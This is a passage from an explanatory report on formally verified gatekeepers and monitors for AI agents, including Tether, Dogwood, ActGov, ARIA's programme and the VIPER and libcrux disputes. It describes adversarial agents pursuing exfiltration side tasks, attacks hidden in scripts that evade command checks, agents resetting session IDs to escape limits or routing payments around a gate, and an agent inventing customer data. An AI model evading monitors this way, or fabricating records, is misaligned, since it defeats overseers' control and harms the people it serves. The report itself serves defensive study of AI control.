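Copying the inventory leaves T unchanged because the agent hasn't seen the contents. If the agent displays the file, T rises to Sensitive, and any less sensitive file it then writes is also labeled Sensitive. Each copy keeps the label of its source, so one rule about uploads still works after the agent has moved the data through ten temporary files.

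### What the Tether team proved

The policy in the experiments has 24 rules. An AI model wrote proofs that the policy has seven invariants, and Lean checked them. Each proof establishes a statement of this form:

∀ ā, ¬bad(exec(S₀, ā))

Here ā is a finite sequence of abstract actions, S₀ is the state at the start, and exec(S₀, ā) is the state after the monitor has handled the whole sequence. The statement says that no sequence, however long, leads to a bad state. The theorem covers every possible starting state, though some invariants make a promise only if the start meets a condition. Three of the seven are:

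- **No secret access.** If the agent starts without Secret data, data labelled Secret never enters its context (the information available to the model).
- **No exfiltration.** Secret data stays on the local network. Sensitive data can also reach the application's own services, such as its database, but nothing else.
- **No tainted escalation.** Once the agent has seen data that is Sensitive, Secret or from an untrusted source, it can't gain higher privileges.

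The secrecy guarantees depend on the labels. A file counts as Public unless someone has written a rule that gives it another label, so the theorem does not protect a password file that no rule covers.

Tether's prototype runs the proved Lean monitor itself, so there is no separate production version that could differ from it. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a faster deployment could run a Rust version and compare it with the Lean one, as AWS does for Cedar.

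### What only tests support

The theorem is about abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Isolate translates system calls into the right ones. If Isolate misses a copy, the monitor keeps the old label on the destination file and may allow an upload that it should refuse.

The team tests this translation with a fuzzer that starts from a random plan, such as "copy A to B, then combine B and C into D". The fuzzer converts the plan directly into abstract actions, which give the correct result for comparison. It also converts the plan into a shell script that carries out each step in a randomly chosen way. A copy might use the ordinary copy command, a chain of programs that pass data to each other, or a system call that moves data without the program reading it. Tether runs the script, and the fuzzer checks whether the monitor reaches the same decision and labels for the script as for the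 abstract actions.

This is also differential testing, but it tests the monitor's input instead of its decisions. It covers only the ways of moving data that the fuzzer's developers included. Trials with an adversarial agent exposed more gaps in Isolate, which the team then fixed.

Some parts have neither a proof nor this kind of test. Tether's trusted base includes the operating system, the tool that records system calls, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime. The prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated services in the experiments, so it can't inspect the contents of encrypted requests to other services.

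### Tether's results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In benign runs, an agent does an ordinary software engineering or system administration task, and in adversarial runs it also pursues a harmful side task. The team compared Tether with an open-source version of auto mode, Claude Code's permission classifier, using Claude Sonnet 5. They tested auto mode with its default rules alone and with Tether's policy text added.

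| Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Of Tether's 74 refusals of benign runs, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files, and seven involved contact with undeclared websites. The team considers these 57 refusals justified. In the other 17, the agent read files marked Secret or Sensitive, often because a command such as a search of the whole disk opened every file. Tether treats the contents of these files as used by the agent.

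Auto mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, because it checks a command before the command runs. On LinuxArena, however, auto mode with Tether's policy blocked 143 of 145 attacks and refused fewer benign runs than Tether did (23 of 1,372, compared with 69).

The table covers only runs that Tether can model. The team first excluded runs that it could not replay from start to finish, including those that needed outside services it could not simulate. It then kept only the runs in which every action took place in the foreground, left a record that Tether could capture, and had effects that Tether's abstract actions describe. This selection favours Tether, because auto mode can also judge actions that Tether cannot model.

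In MonitoringBenchHonest, 28.2% of runs needed a judgement about content, and in LinuxArena, 22.1% did. For example, an agent might insert malicious code into a file that it has permission to edit. The system calls look the same as for a useful edit, so no rule about the flow of data can separate the two. (Tether also shares the general limits of monitors that observe a single run.)

Background processes and databases account for many of the other excluded runs. With a stricter policy that forbids both, Tether could intercept a further 36.3% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. In those runs it would stop the agent or prompt the user without determining whether the action was harmful.

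The zero-failure bound would put Tether's miss rate below 0.9% with 95% confidence if the 344 attacks were a random sample of the attacks it can model, but they weren't. The 199 attacks from MonitoringBenchHonest cover only four side tasks, so many of them are probably similar. The team also refined the policy by trying successive drafts on runs from the benchmarks, so it may fit these attacks better than new ones. This tuning doesn't weaken the theorem, because Lean checked the seven invariants for the final policy.

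### Rules about sequences of calls

Ordinary Cedar rules apply to one request at a time, so they can limit a single payment but not a running total. In summer 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done. An example rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour.

Dogwood can also express a rule similar to the payments gatekeeper. One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* adds up the transfers an agent has requested in the past five minutes, including the current one, and forbids the current transfer if the total reaches 3,000. With transfers of 1,000 each, the gateway allows two and refuses the third. Like the original payments gatekeeper, the rule doesn't require positive amounts, so another component has to reject negative ones.

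A rule of this kind is easy to get slightly wrong, because changing one word can change what it allows. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes a $5,000 cap and an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the gateway checks them, while a rule that adds up requested transfers refuses the third.

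The history a rule can check is also limited to the last 24 hours of a single session. The caller chooses the session ID, so an agent that controls its own ID can reset the total to zero by starting a new session. AWS warns that per-session limits are not a security control against a determined caller. Changing a rule about past events also ends every open session, and each new session starts with an empty history.

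AWS's solver-based analysis does not work on a set of policies that refers to past events, so a company can't use it to check that its spending rule has no gaps. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of letting Cedar policies refer to past events. Customers can still test a rule in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them.

Sistla and colleagues, whose system competes with Dogwood, also point out that Dogwood keeps a list of past events but doesn't label files, so a rule against uploading the server inventory has to trace each copy through the list. If an agent has three ways to copy a file, covering every chain of up to three copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns. AgentCore allows only 25 policies of this kind per engine, each with at most three references to past events. A simpler rule could forbid uploading any file that the agent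 wrote after reading the inventory, but it would also block harmless files.

### Solvers that check the policy

Google's solver-based verifier for CEL (Common Expression Language), a language for short conditions in policies and configuration files, found the port 81 counterexample described in an earlier section. It checks the policy but not the engine that applies it.

In another of Google's examples, a rule allows ports 80 and 443, but only in production. An AI agent rewrites it and drops some brackets, so the new rule means "port 80 in production, or port 443 anywhere". When the solver checks whether the two rules are equivalent, it returns a request for port 443 outside production as a counterexample. Engineers can also state assumptions and a conclusion, for instance that if nobody has approved a request and the requester is not an administrator, the policy must refuse it.

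The verifier reports each property as verified, violated or inconclusive. A result is inconclusive when a possible violation depends on a custom function the verifier has no model of. Google writes that every reported violation is a real bug. For safety, it matters more that every property reported as verified holds. That depends on a correct translation from CEL into the solver's formulas and, for nested data, on how deep the engineer lets the solver search.

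ActGov, which the section on safety properties introduced, also checks its policies with a solver. It reduces each tool call to a record r with a fixed set of possible values, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email. Before deployment, the solver searches for a record r and a decision v that satisfy

Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Safe(r, v)

Zhang and colleagues deploy a policy only if the solver proves that no possible record makes the policy give an unsafe decision. The proof doesn't cover whether the values that a language model fills in at run time are correct. If the model records an attacker's address as one that the user supplied, the policy can allow the email even though the proof still holds.

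### The systems compared

All six systems assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor, so the table leaves that out.

| System | Proved | Tested | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Seven properties of the Lean model, for every policy | Agreement between the Rust code and the model; the parser | The request describes the action correctly |
| Mashin | In the Rocq model, a check comes before any outside effect, and refused instructions have none | Agreement with the specification on over 70,000 random inputs | The running system matches whatever the tests ran |
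| Tether | Seven invariants of one policy, for traces of any length | The translation from system calls to abstract actions | Correct labels; the operating system, tracer and proxy |
| Dogwood in AgentCore | Nothing about rules that refer to past events | Decisions in a trial mode, if the customer uses it | A complete history and honest session IDs |
| Google's CEL verifier | Properties that the engineer chooses, for all inputs within the search limits | The policy, with ordinary unit tests | The translation into formulas; the engine that applies the policy |
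| ActGov | Chosen safety conditions, for every possible record | Resistance to prompt injection on two benchmarks | The language model fills in the records correctly |

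## Whether a verified gatekeeper makes an agent safe

A company that has proved its payments gatekeeper correct may want to conclude that the agent behind it is safe. That conclusion needs four premises besides the proof:

1. The gatekeeper never allows an action that would break property P.
2. Every relevant action passes through the gatekeeper.
3. The gatekeeper has the facts that matter about each action.
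4. Property P rules out the harms people care about.
5. Each action has the effects that the gatekeeper's rules assume.
6. Therefore, the agent causes none of those harms.

A proof about the gatekeeper establishes only the first line.

### A payment to the wrong person

Suppose a fraudster sends the agent an invoice that looks like one from the company's regular paper supplier but has the fraudster's account number on it. The agent asks to pay 40,000 cents ($400). The running total is 0, so the gatekeeper approves the payment and the fraudster receives the money. The gatekeeper worked as proved, and no payment bypassed it. The fourth premise failed because the property limits how much the agent spends but not who receives the money.

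The company could add a rule that the agent may pay only approved suppliers, but then the third premise becomes the weak point. If the gatekeeper checks the supplier's name in the agent's request, the agent can give the right name with the wrong account number. If it checks the account number against a list, the fraudster can try to persuade an employee to change the number on the list.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a simulated online shop. The agent had to identify the customer before changing an order. When the customer hesitated to give any details, the agent looked up an invented customer, "John Doe" at ZIP code 12345, and the shop's software accepted the look-up. A gatekeeper that checked only for a successful look-up would have let the agent change the order.

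The fifth premise can fail if the gatekeeper and the payment service use different currencies. If the agent buys from a British shop, the gatekeeper may approve 100,000 as cents while the payment service charges 100,000 pence. A pound is worth more than a dollar, so more than $1,000 leaves the account.

The second premise, complete mediation, can fail even if the agent has no other payment tool, because the agent can email the accounts department and ask someone there to pay the invoice.

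The company can fix each of these faults with another rule or check, but only after someone has thought of the fault. Some harms also depend on content that no fixed rule can judge, as in more than a fifth of the recorded runs in each of the Tether team's benchmarks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, the software engineer David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which uses mathematics to support the whole argument. Hatfield-Dodds summarized the proposal in a talk that October as having three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

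For payments, the world model would cover the bank, the exchange rate, the suppliers and the fraudsters as well as the gatekeeper. The specification could limit risk instead of forbidding an outcome entirely. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. One way to write such a bound is

P_W(H | a) ≤ P_W(H | do nothing) + ε

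where H is the harm (here, a payment to a fraudster), a is the proposed action, ε is the extra risk the company accepts, and P_W is the probability according to the world model W.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the company could require the bound to hold for every model in a set. Suppose it estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of invoices are fraudulent, and it accepts a risk of 0.5% per payment. The bound fails if 1% are fraudulent, so the gatekeeper must refuse every invoice until the company adds a check that catches just over half of the fraudulent ones. With a set of models, the fifth premise requires only that the real world resembles one of them. A wider set makes that premise easier to believe but causes the gatekeeper to refuse more invoices.

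### ARIA's gatekeeper programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, turned these ideas into a £59 million programme with Dalrymple as its first director. Under the original thesis, from early 2024, the programme would show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, then use that demonstration to help build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through verifiable gatekeepers.

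Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a second thesis in May 2026 that redirected the programme towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Her reasons were that AI had progressed faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The faster progress also led the programme to move £18 million from training specialized AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that broadening the tools would do more good than funding specialized systems to use them.

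ARIA also reports on its *Safeguarded AI* web page that events had disproved an earlier hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme had planned to demonstrate a way of giving people access to such systems that was safer than a general chat service. ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for applications that combine software with physical equipment. It is now spending £22 million on eight security projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

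These reasons point to a practical limit, since a gatekeeper protects people only from agents whose operators use one, but none of them shows that the proofs don't work. The second thesis still lists energy grids, medical devices and transport as later targets, so ARIA has postponed the attempt to model physical systems rather than abandoned it.

### Objections to modelling the world

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent that effort asking directly which threats worry them and why those threats would or wouldn't happen. One reply is that a written model gives other people something definite to test. Ammann's programme also includes research on comparing a system's observations with the model while the system runs. The company could use this method to compare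 actual fraud with its assumed maximum of 1%, and tighten its rules if the real figure was higher. This would reduce later losses but would not prevent the ones that revealed the mistake.

Other critics point out that engineers have no proofs of how complex machines will behave in the physical world. Developers of self-driving cars verify parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Supporters answer that each branch of engineering already has formal models, tested by experiment, and design rules based on them. Engineers also allow a safety margin for whatever the models leave out. This is a good reply for bridges and circuits, where long experience shows how large the margin should be, but a weaker one for an agent under attack, because an attacker looks for the cases the models leave out.

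The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to verify that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody knows what much of the genetic material already in the human body does. Simulation is also far from being able to show that a product is safe. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell that biologists had simplified, and a human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of the body to start from.

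Defenders of the approach reply that they aim to prove narrower properties, such as that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. This proof needs a list of DNA sequences and a description of the machine, but no model of the human body. However, the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

The same reply works for payments. Proving that an agent never pays a fraudster requires a model of fraud, but proving that it stays within a spending limit doesn't, and the limit caps the loss whether or not the recipient is honest. In general, a property is easier to guarantee when it depends less on what happens after an action leaves the gatekeeper.

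### Objections to verifying AI systems

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can usefully verify the AI model itself, because even a small one has too many learned parameters. Treating those parameters as exact simplifies the mathematics, but the conclusions then don't apply to the real program, which rounds its results.

Supporters reply that engineers can design a system so that the part needing a proof is easy to verify. A gatekeeper is one such design. The proof about the payments code holds no matter which model proposes the payments. This answers the objection for any property that a gatekeeper can enforce. For other harms, such as bad advice in an email that breaks no rule, people still have to rely on the model.

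Another proposal is to have AI write verified software and use it instead of general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but gives two reasons why it can't replace work on AI safety. First, explicit programs are unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned models. Second, a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent once somebody writes a loop that gets the next action from it and carries it out. People who favour gatekeepers can accept both points, because they want to check a learned model's actions, not replace the model. But whoever writes the loop can also leave out the gatekeeper, which is why ARIA's original plan depended on wide agreement.

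Critics in 2024 also expected AI to speed up proofs but to help little with models and specifications, at least until it far surpassed human experts. AI has since sped up proofs, as in the Signal project. Agents also helped write that project's specifications, so the critics' doubts look too pessimistic for software, but there is no comparable success in modelling human biology. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds tools that help people examine both.

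A last objection is that someone who uses a service over the internet can't tell whether it is running the program that was verified. Ammann treats this as an open problem and suggests building on supply-chain security and on confidential computing, in which hardware protects a program from the computer's owner. A company that runs its own gatekeeper has an easier task, because it can build the program itself from the verified code.

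### What gates do to the agent's work

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how gates affect the number of tasks an agent completes. Both used simulated customer service, and neither used a formally verified gate.

Sah and colleagues tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, running each task three times. One version of the agent called its tools directly. Another had a planning step and a gate, and used the same model for every role. The gate was a language model given the airline's or shop's rules. If the gate refused three times in a row, the next step went ahead anyway, but this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs that had some kind of gate.

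The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed and the share they completed without the team's audit program finding a violation.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no gate | Completed, with gate | Completed safely, no gate | Completed safely, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
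| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

This is the study mentioned earlier, in which the gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues call the gap between safe actions and safe tasks the "verifier tax", and they summarize the result in one table as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate). The figures above don't support that summary, because safe success was already close to zero without the gate and stayed the same or rose slightly with it. Dantas and colleagues do give the claim their lowest rating for certainty.

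The 94% figure is also less impressive than it sounds. It applies to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where 93.7% of its runs contained invented or unsupported data, such as the "John Doe" look-up. The gate's instructions were to approve any tool that searches for a customer, so it probably let many of these look-ups through. Sah and colleagues also mention only three refusals on safety grounds for this model in retail, which suggests that the 94% doesn't cover most of the violations their audit found.

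Refusals alone reduced task completion only slightly, from 21.3% in runs with no refusals or tool errors to 18.7% in runs with only refusals. The version with the gate used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), but the planning step accounts for some of the increase.

The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* are short programs that compare each proposed change with the airline's database. On 50 tasks from a newer version of the same benchmark, four such gates raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o mini from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave nearly the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that test.

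Blocking actions can raise the success rate because the benchmark's airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures without gates, the agent left the database in the wrong state and received no error message. A gate blocks the wrong change and returns a reason, so the agent can try something else. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation the policy doesn't allow. The gate checks the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says. Agents with gates succeeded in all 16 attempts at this task, while those without succeeded at most once in 16. In a retail test where the tools already enforced their own rules, gates brought no improvement.

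The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. If its rule was mistaken, proving that the code followed the rule would not have prevented any of those errors.

The two studies also measure different things. *Reason Less, Verify More* counts a run as successful if the database ends in the right state, even if the agent broke a rule on the way, so its results are comparable to the "completed" columns in the table, not the "completed safely" ones. On that measure, the gates that read the database helped considerably and the language-model gate made little difference. The models and tasks also differed, so the type of gate may not fully explain the results.

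After a refusal, the agent still has to find an acceptable alternative. In one airline task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five times. Agent-C, a system described by Dantas and colleagues, avoids this by running a solver while the model writes a tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

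### The conclusion that a proof supports

The payments proof does support a narrower argument:

1. The gatekeeper never approves payments that add up to more than $1,000.
2. Money leaves the account only through payments that the gatekeeper has approved.
3. The payment service never takes more than the approved amount.
4. Therefore, the company can lose at most $1,000 from the account through the agent's payments.

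The conclusion follows even if the agent is confused, badly trained or under a fraudster's control. The company needs evidence for the second and third premises, but both are about a few pieces of software that its engineers can inspect and test. It doesn't need to know how common fraud is or whether its suppliers are honest. The conclusion doesn't rule out the $400 payment to the fraudster, or further payments to the same person until the total reaches $1,000, so the company can set the limit at an amount it could afford to lose.

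A limit like this works best when the harm grows with something the gatekeeper can count, such as money, refunds or deleted files. It works much less well for email, because an agent provably limited to ten messages a day could still send the whole customer database in the first one.

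## How to word a claim of verification

A company that has proved the spending-limit theorem may tell its customers, "Our spending control is formally verified." Customers can't tell from this sentence which program the proof is about, what the theorem covers or what it assumes. Some may conclude that the agent can't lose more than $1,000 of their money, and others that it can't pay a fraudster. A scoped claim gives readers enough detail to work out which of these conclusions the evidence supports.

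### The parts of a scoped claim

The table shows the company's sentence rewritten as a scoped claim. In this example, the company compiles the repaired Lean gatekeeper and runs it behind a connector, a small program that receives the agent's requests and sends approved payments to the payment service. The release number, reviewers and test count are fictional.

| Part | For the payments gatekeeper |
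|---|---|
| Artifact and version | The function `step` in release 2.3, compiled with Lean 4.34.0 |
| Property in words | The money paid out through the gatekeeper never exceeds $1,000 |
| Property as a theorem | `∀ requests : List Int, (run requests).paid ≤ limit`, where `limit` is 100,000 cents |
| Inputs and run lengths | Every finite series of requests for whole numbers of cents, including negative ones, with both totals starting at 0 |
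| Model and assumptions | One copy of the gatekeeper handles requests one at a time; the payment service never takes more than the approved amount; no payment bypasses the gatekeeper |
| Trusted base | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime; the connector; the operating system; the processor |
| Proof checker | Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent one; the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms |
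| Reviewers of the specification | Two engineers who did not write it, and the finance manager who set the limit |
| Only tested | The connector, in 500 simulated sessions, none of which overspent |
| Excluded | Who receives the money; fees and currency conversion; restarts that lose the totals; whether the gatekeeper approves every payment within the limit |

The claim has to name the version. If a programmer changes `step` for release 2.4, the company has to check the proof again before repeating the claim.

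Customers need the property stated in words, and experts need the theorem so they can check that the statement doesn't go beyond what was proved. For example, if the theorem covers only one account, "The agent can never overspend" is too strong, because the agent might have access to another account.

The company can help make the assumptions true, for example by running only one copy of the gatekeeper and keeping the company's card number away from the agent. It has less control over the trusted base, most of which other people built. But readers can use a list of those components to see which security notices to watch for, such as one about the memory fault in Lean's runtime.

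Readers have more reason to trust the specification if the people who reviewed it didn't write it themselves.

The claim should include the number of test sessions because "we also tested the connector" could mean five sessions or five million. If the 500 sessions were a random sample of real use, they would support a failure rate below about 0.6%, but simulated sessions don't support any such figure by themselves.

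The company should list what the proof does not cover, even though an expert could infer some of these exclusions from the theorem. A customer who sees no mention of currency conversion may assume that the proof covers it.

### A claim based on 20 tests

Suppose release 1.0 was the original gatekeeper, which passed the 20 tests in the earlier section. The company might have written, "We have thoroughly tested our spending control, and it never exceeds the limit." The second half of that sentence is about every possible series of requests, but the company had tried only 20. A scoped version would be:

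> Release 1.0 of the gatekeeper gave the expected answers in 20 tests that our engineers chose by hand. Each test started from a total of zero and made between 1 and 1,001 requests, one at a time, for amounts from 1 to 250,000 cents. We did not test zero or negative amounts, simultaneous requests or restarts. The tests are not a random sample of real use, so they do not show how often the gatekeeper fails.

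Release 1.0 lets an agent spend $1,500 by first requesting a negative payment, so the company's original sentence was false. The scoped version is true, and its third sentence gives readers a reason to ask what happens when an amount is negative. The company should also publish the tests and their expected results so that readers can check both.

### The VIPER microprocessor

A claim of proof about a microprocessor in the 1980s led to a lawsuit in 1991. Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed the processor, called VIPER, for equipment whose failure could kill people. As MacKenzie (1996) recounts in *Knowing Machines*, they couldn't prove directly that the detailed circuit design did what the specification required. They planned to connect the two through a chain of four descriptions:

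- The top-level specification defines what each instruction should do.
- The major-state machine divides each instruction into steps.
- The block model shows the processor's main components and how they connect.
- The gate-level design has enough detail to control the equipment that makes the chips.

In a 1987 account, the RSRE team presented VIPER as proved down to the gate level, but said that part of the chain was still under construction. Marketing material from that year advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip". By 1989, the evidence was more mixed.

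| Connection | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Top-level specification to major-state machine | A complete machine-checked proof |
| Top-level specification to block model | An unfinished machine-checked proof |
| Block model to gate-level design | Simulation and case-by-case checks |
| Gate-level design to physical chip | Tests of the chips |

Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge did the machine-checked work under a contract from RSRE. Proving the first connection took her six person-months and more than a million inference steps. But both descriptions used the same symbol for the arithmetic-logic unit, which does the processor's calculations, and the proof did not cover what the symbol stood for, so it would have held whatever the unit calculated. For the second connection, Cohn worked out what each instruction did in the block model but did not finish comparing the results with the top-level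 specification.

#### Cohn's warning

In 1989, Cohn warned in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that buyers could misunderstand the word "verified". Like Fetzer, she argued that a proof can't cover a physical device. It can't cover a designer's intention either, so it can only connect written descriptions of the two. She had found minor errors in VIPER's top two descriptions that did not appear in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. She had also accidentally swapped two line names in her own formal version of the block model, and had derived plausible results from it before noticing the mistake during an unsystematic inspection.

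Cohn asked anyone who calls a system verified to state which behaviours the proof leaves out, how detailed the descriptions are, and what the proof assumes about the starting state and normal operation. VIPER's top-level specification, for example, left out what happens when an operator resets the processor or the memory fails to respond. Such assumptions appear as explicit conditions in a formal theorem, but Cohn pointed out that advertisements and other informal summaries can easily omit them.

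She thought the marketing claim of a proof about "the chip" was perhaps just imprecisely worded. But she knew of no formal proof at or near the gate level, so the marketing claim of a proof about the gate-level design could be false, depending on what "proven" meant.

In a separate review for NASA, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded that there was not enough evidence for the claim of a gate-level proof. They also found a gap in the specification, which defined addition on strings of bits but never mentioned signed numbers. A programmer therefore couldn't use it to prove that a VIPER program correctly adds, say, −2 and 5. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, wrote in a foreword that more work remained. He was still confident in the design because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests of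 actual chips.

#### The legal dispute

By then, companies had invested in VIPER. According to a July 1990 press report that Windley (1990) circulated, Teknis, an Australian company that was using the chip in a control system for railway crossings, had threatened legal action. In January 1991, Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had licensed VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation.

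The ministry contested the case. A minister told Parliament that there was "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved in a formal mathematical sense, according to Hansard (1991). He added that nobody had found an error in the design and that VIPER was more rigorously documented and tested than any other commercial microprocessor. Charter went into liquidation before a court heard the case, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof.

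Charter had problems besides wording. MacKenzie reports that VIPER was too simple and slow for many uses and that potential customers preferred processors they already knew, even ones with known bugs. He also confirms that nobody had found a bug in the VIPER chips.

The two sides could have agreed on every row of the table above and still disagreed about the word "proof". Cohn, Brock and Hunt reserved it for complete formal reasoning. Others could reply that most published mathematics isn't fully formal either. If the marketing had described the evidence for each connection separately, customers could have decided how much to rely on it without settling what counts as a proof.

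### The libcrux dispute

A similar argument began in February 2026 over libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library from the security company Cryspen. Cryspen's marketing said the library "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance", according to *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) by Symbolic Software, another security company. Symbolic Software took this to mean that the library was safe to use and free of bugs.

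#### Faults outside the proofs

The post begins by describing a fault from November 2025. Given the same starting value, the library produced different keys and signatures on different computers. The cause was unverified fallback code for processors that lack a certain instruction.

Symbolic Software then lists five more faults in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries, the last of which it added in March:

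- One library skipped a check that its standard requires, so an attacker could force two parties to use a predictable shared secret.
- A 32-bit message counter could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library would then reuse values that must never repeat, which can expose the messages.
- The library accepted two different forms of the same digital signature, which can confuse systems that use signatures to identify transactions.
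- A misplaced step in key generation reduced the number of possible starting values from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹. Guessing one would still be impractical.
- One malformed message could crash a program. The verified decryption code correctly returned an error, but the unverified code around it handled the error badly.

#### Cryspen's answer

Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writing that formal verification does not make a library free of bugs and that Cryspen had not yet verified all of libcrux. The reply accepted responsibility for the November fault and mentioned one other, in an unverified wrapper. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and invited people to look for one.

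Bhargavan also described the record of HACL\*, an older verified library whose code libcrux partly reuses. Tools generate 135,000 lines of its code from verified sources, and about 1,800 further lines are unverified. Over nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified code.

#### Errors in a specification and a proof

Symbolic Software accepted the invitation, and its *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports three errors in the formal material for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers.

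Two of them are in the specification. One step of ML-KEM expands a small number x of d bits into a larger one, and the specification calculated it as

⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. To round to the nearest whole number, the added constant should be half the divisor, or 2ᵈ⁻¹. With d = 1 and x = 0, the formula gives 832, but the correct answer is 0. The other error is a missing conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial. In both cases, the Rust code was correct and the specification was wrong.

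The third error is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit. By default, the proof tool accepts statements in slow modules without checking them, so it never rejected the lemma. Cryspen's status page listed the lemma's module as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

Running the skipped proofs should have exposed these two errors. The code and the specification give different answers, so any attempt at a sound proof that they agree would have failed. Symbolic Software argues that even completed proofs would have shown only that the code matched the wrong specification, but that can't be right for these errors.

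#### Facts and words

Anyone with the source code can check some of the disputed facts. Bhargavan wrote that contributors must reverify all the code before Cryspen accepts a change. Symbolic Software reported that no automated check in the repository enables the proofs of slow modules. Both statements can be true only if "reverify" includes runs that skip proofs. The records of those runs would show what the tool checked.

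Other parts of the dispute are about the word "verified". Both companies agree that libcrux combines verified and unverified code. Symbolic Software thinks it is misleading to call such a library formally verified, while Bhargavan points to documentation of what Cryspen has proved about each module. They also seem to mean different things by a bug in verified code. All three later findings contradict Bhargavan if the phrase includes the specification and the proof, but none does if it covers only the Rust code, because none shows that code giving a wrong answer. Bhargavan's post doesn't address these findings because it predates them.

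The companies also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen published no warning about the November fault and closed Symbolic Software's proposed fixes before adopting them itself. Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively with Cryspen and be patient while it investigates.

A claim with a clearly stated scope would have prevented much of the argument about wording. For each module, Cryspen could state the property verified, the version of the specification, and the date the tool last checked the whole proof with nothing skipped.

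### Published lists of assumptions

Several teams already publish most of the parts of a scoped claim. For example, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026), which covers Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, separates what people have to review from what Lean checks. People need to review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards and the theorems about the library's public functions. Lean checks the proofs and intermediate results, so the team could leave most of the proof work to AI agents without anyone having to review it.

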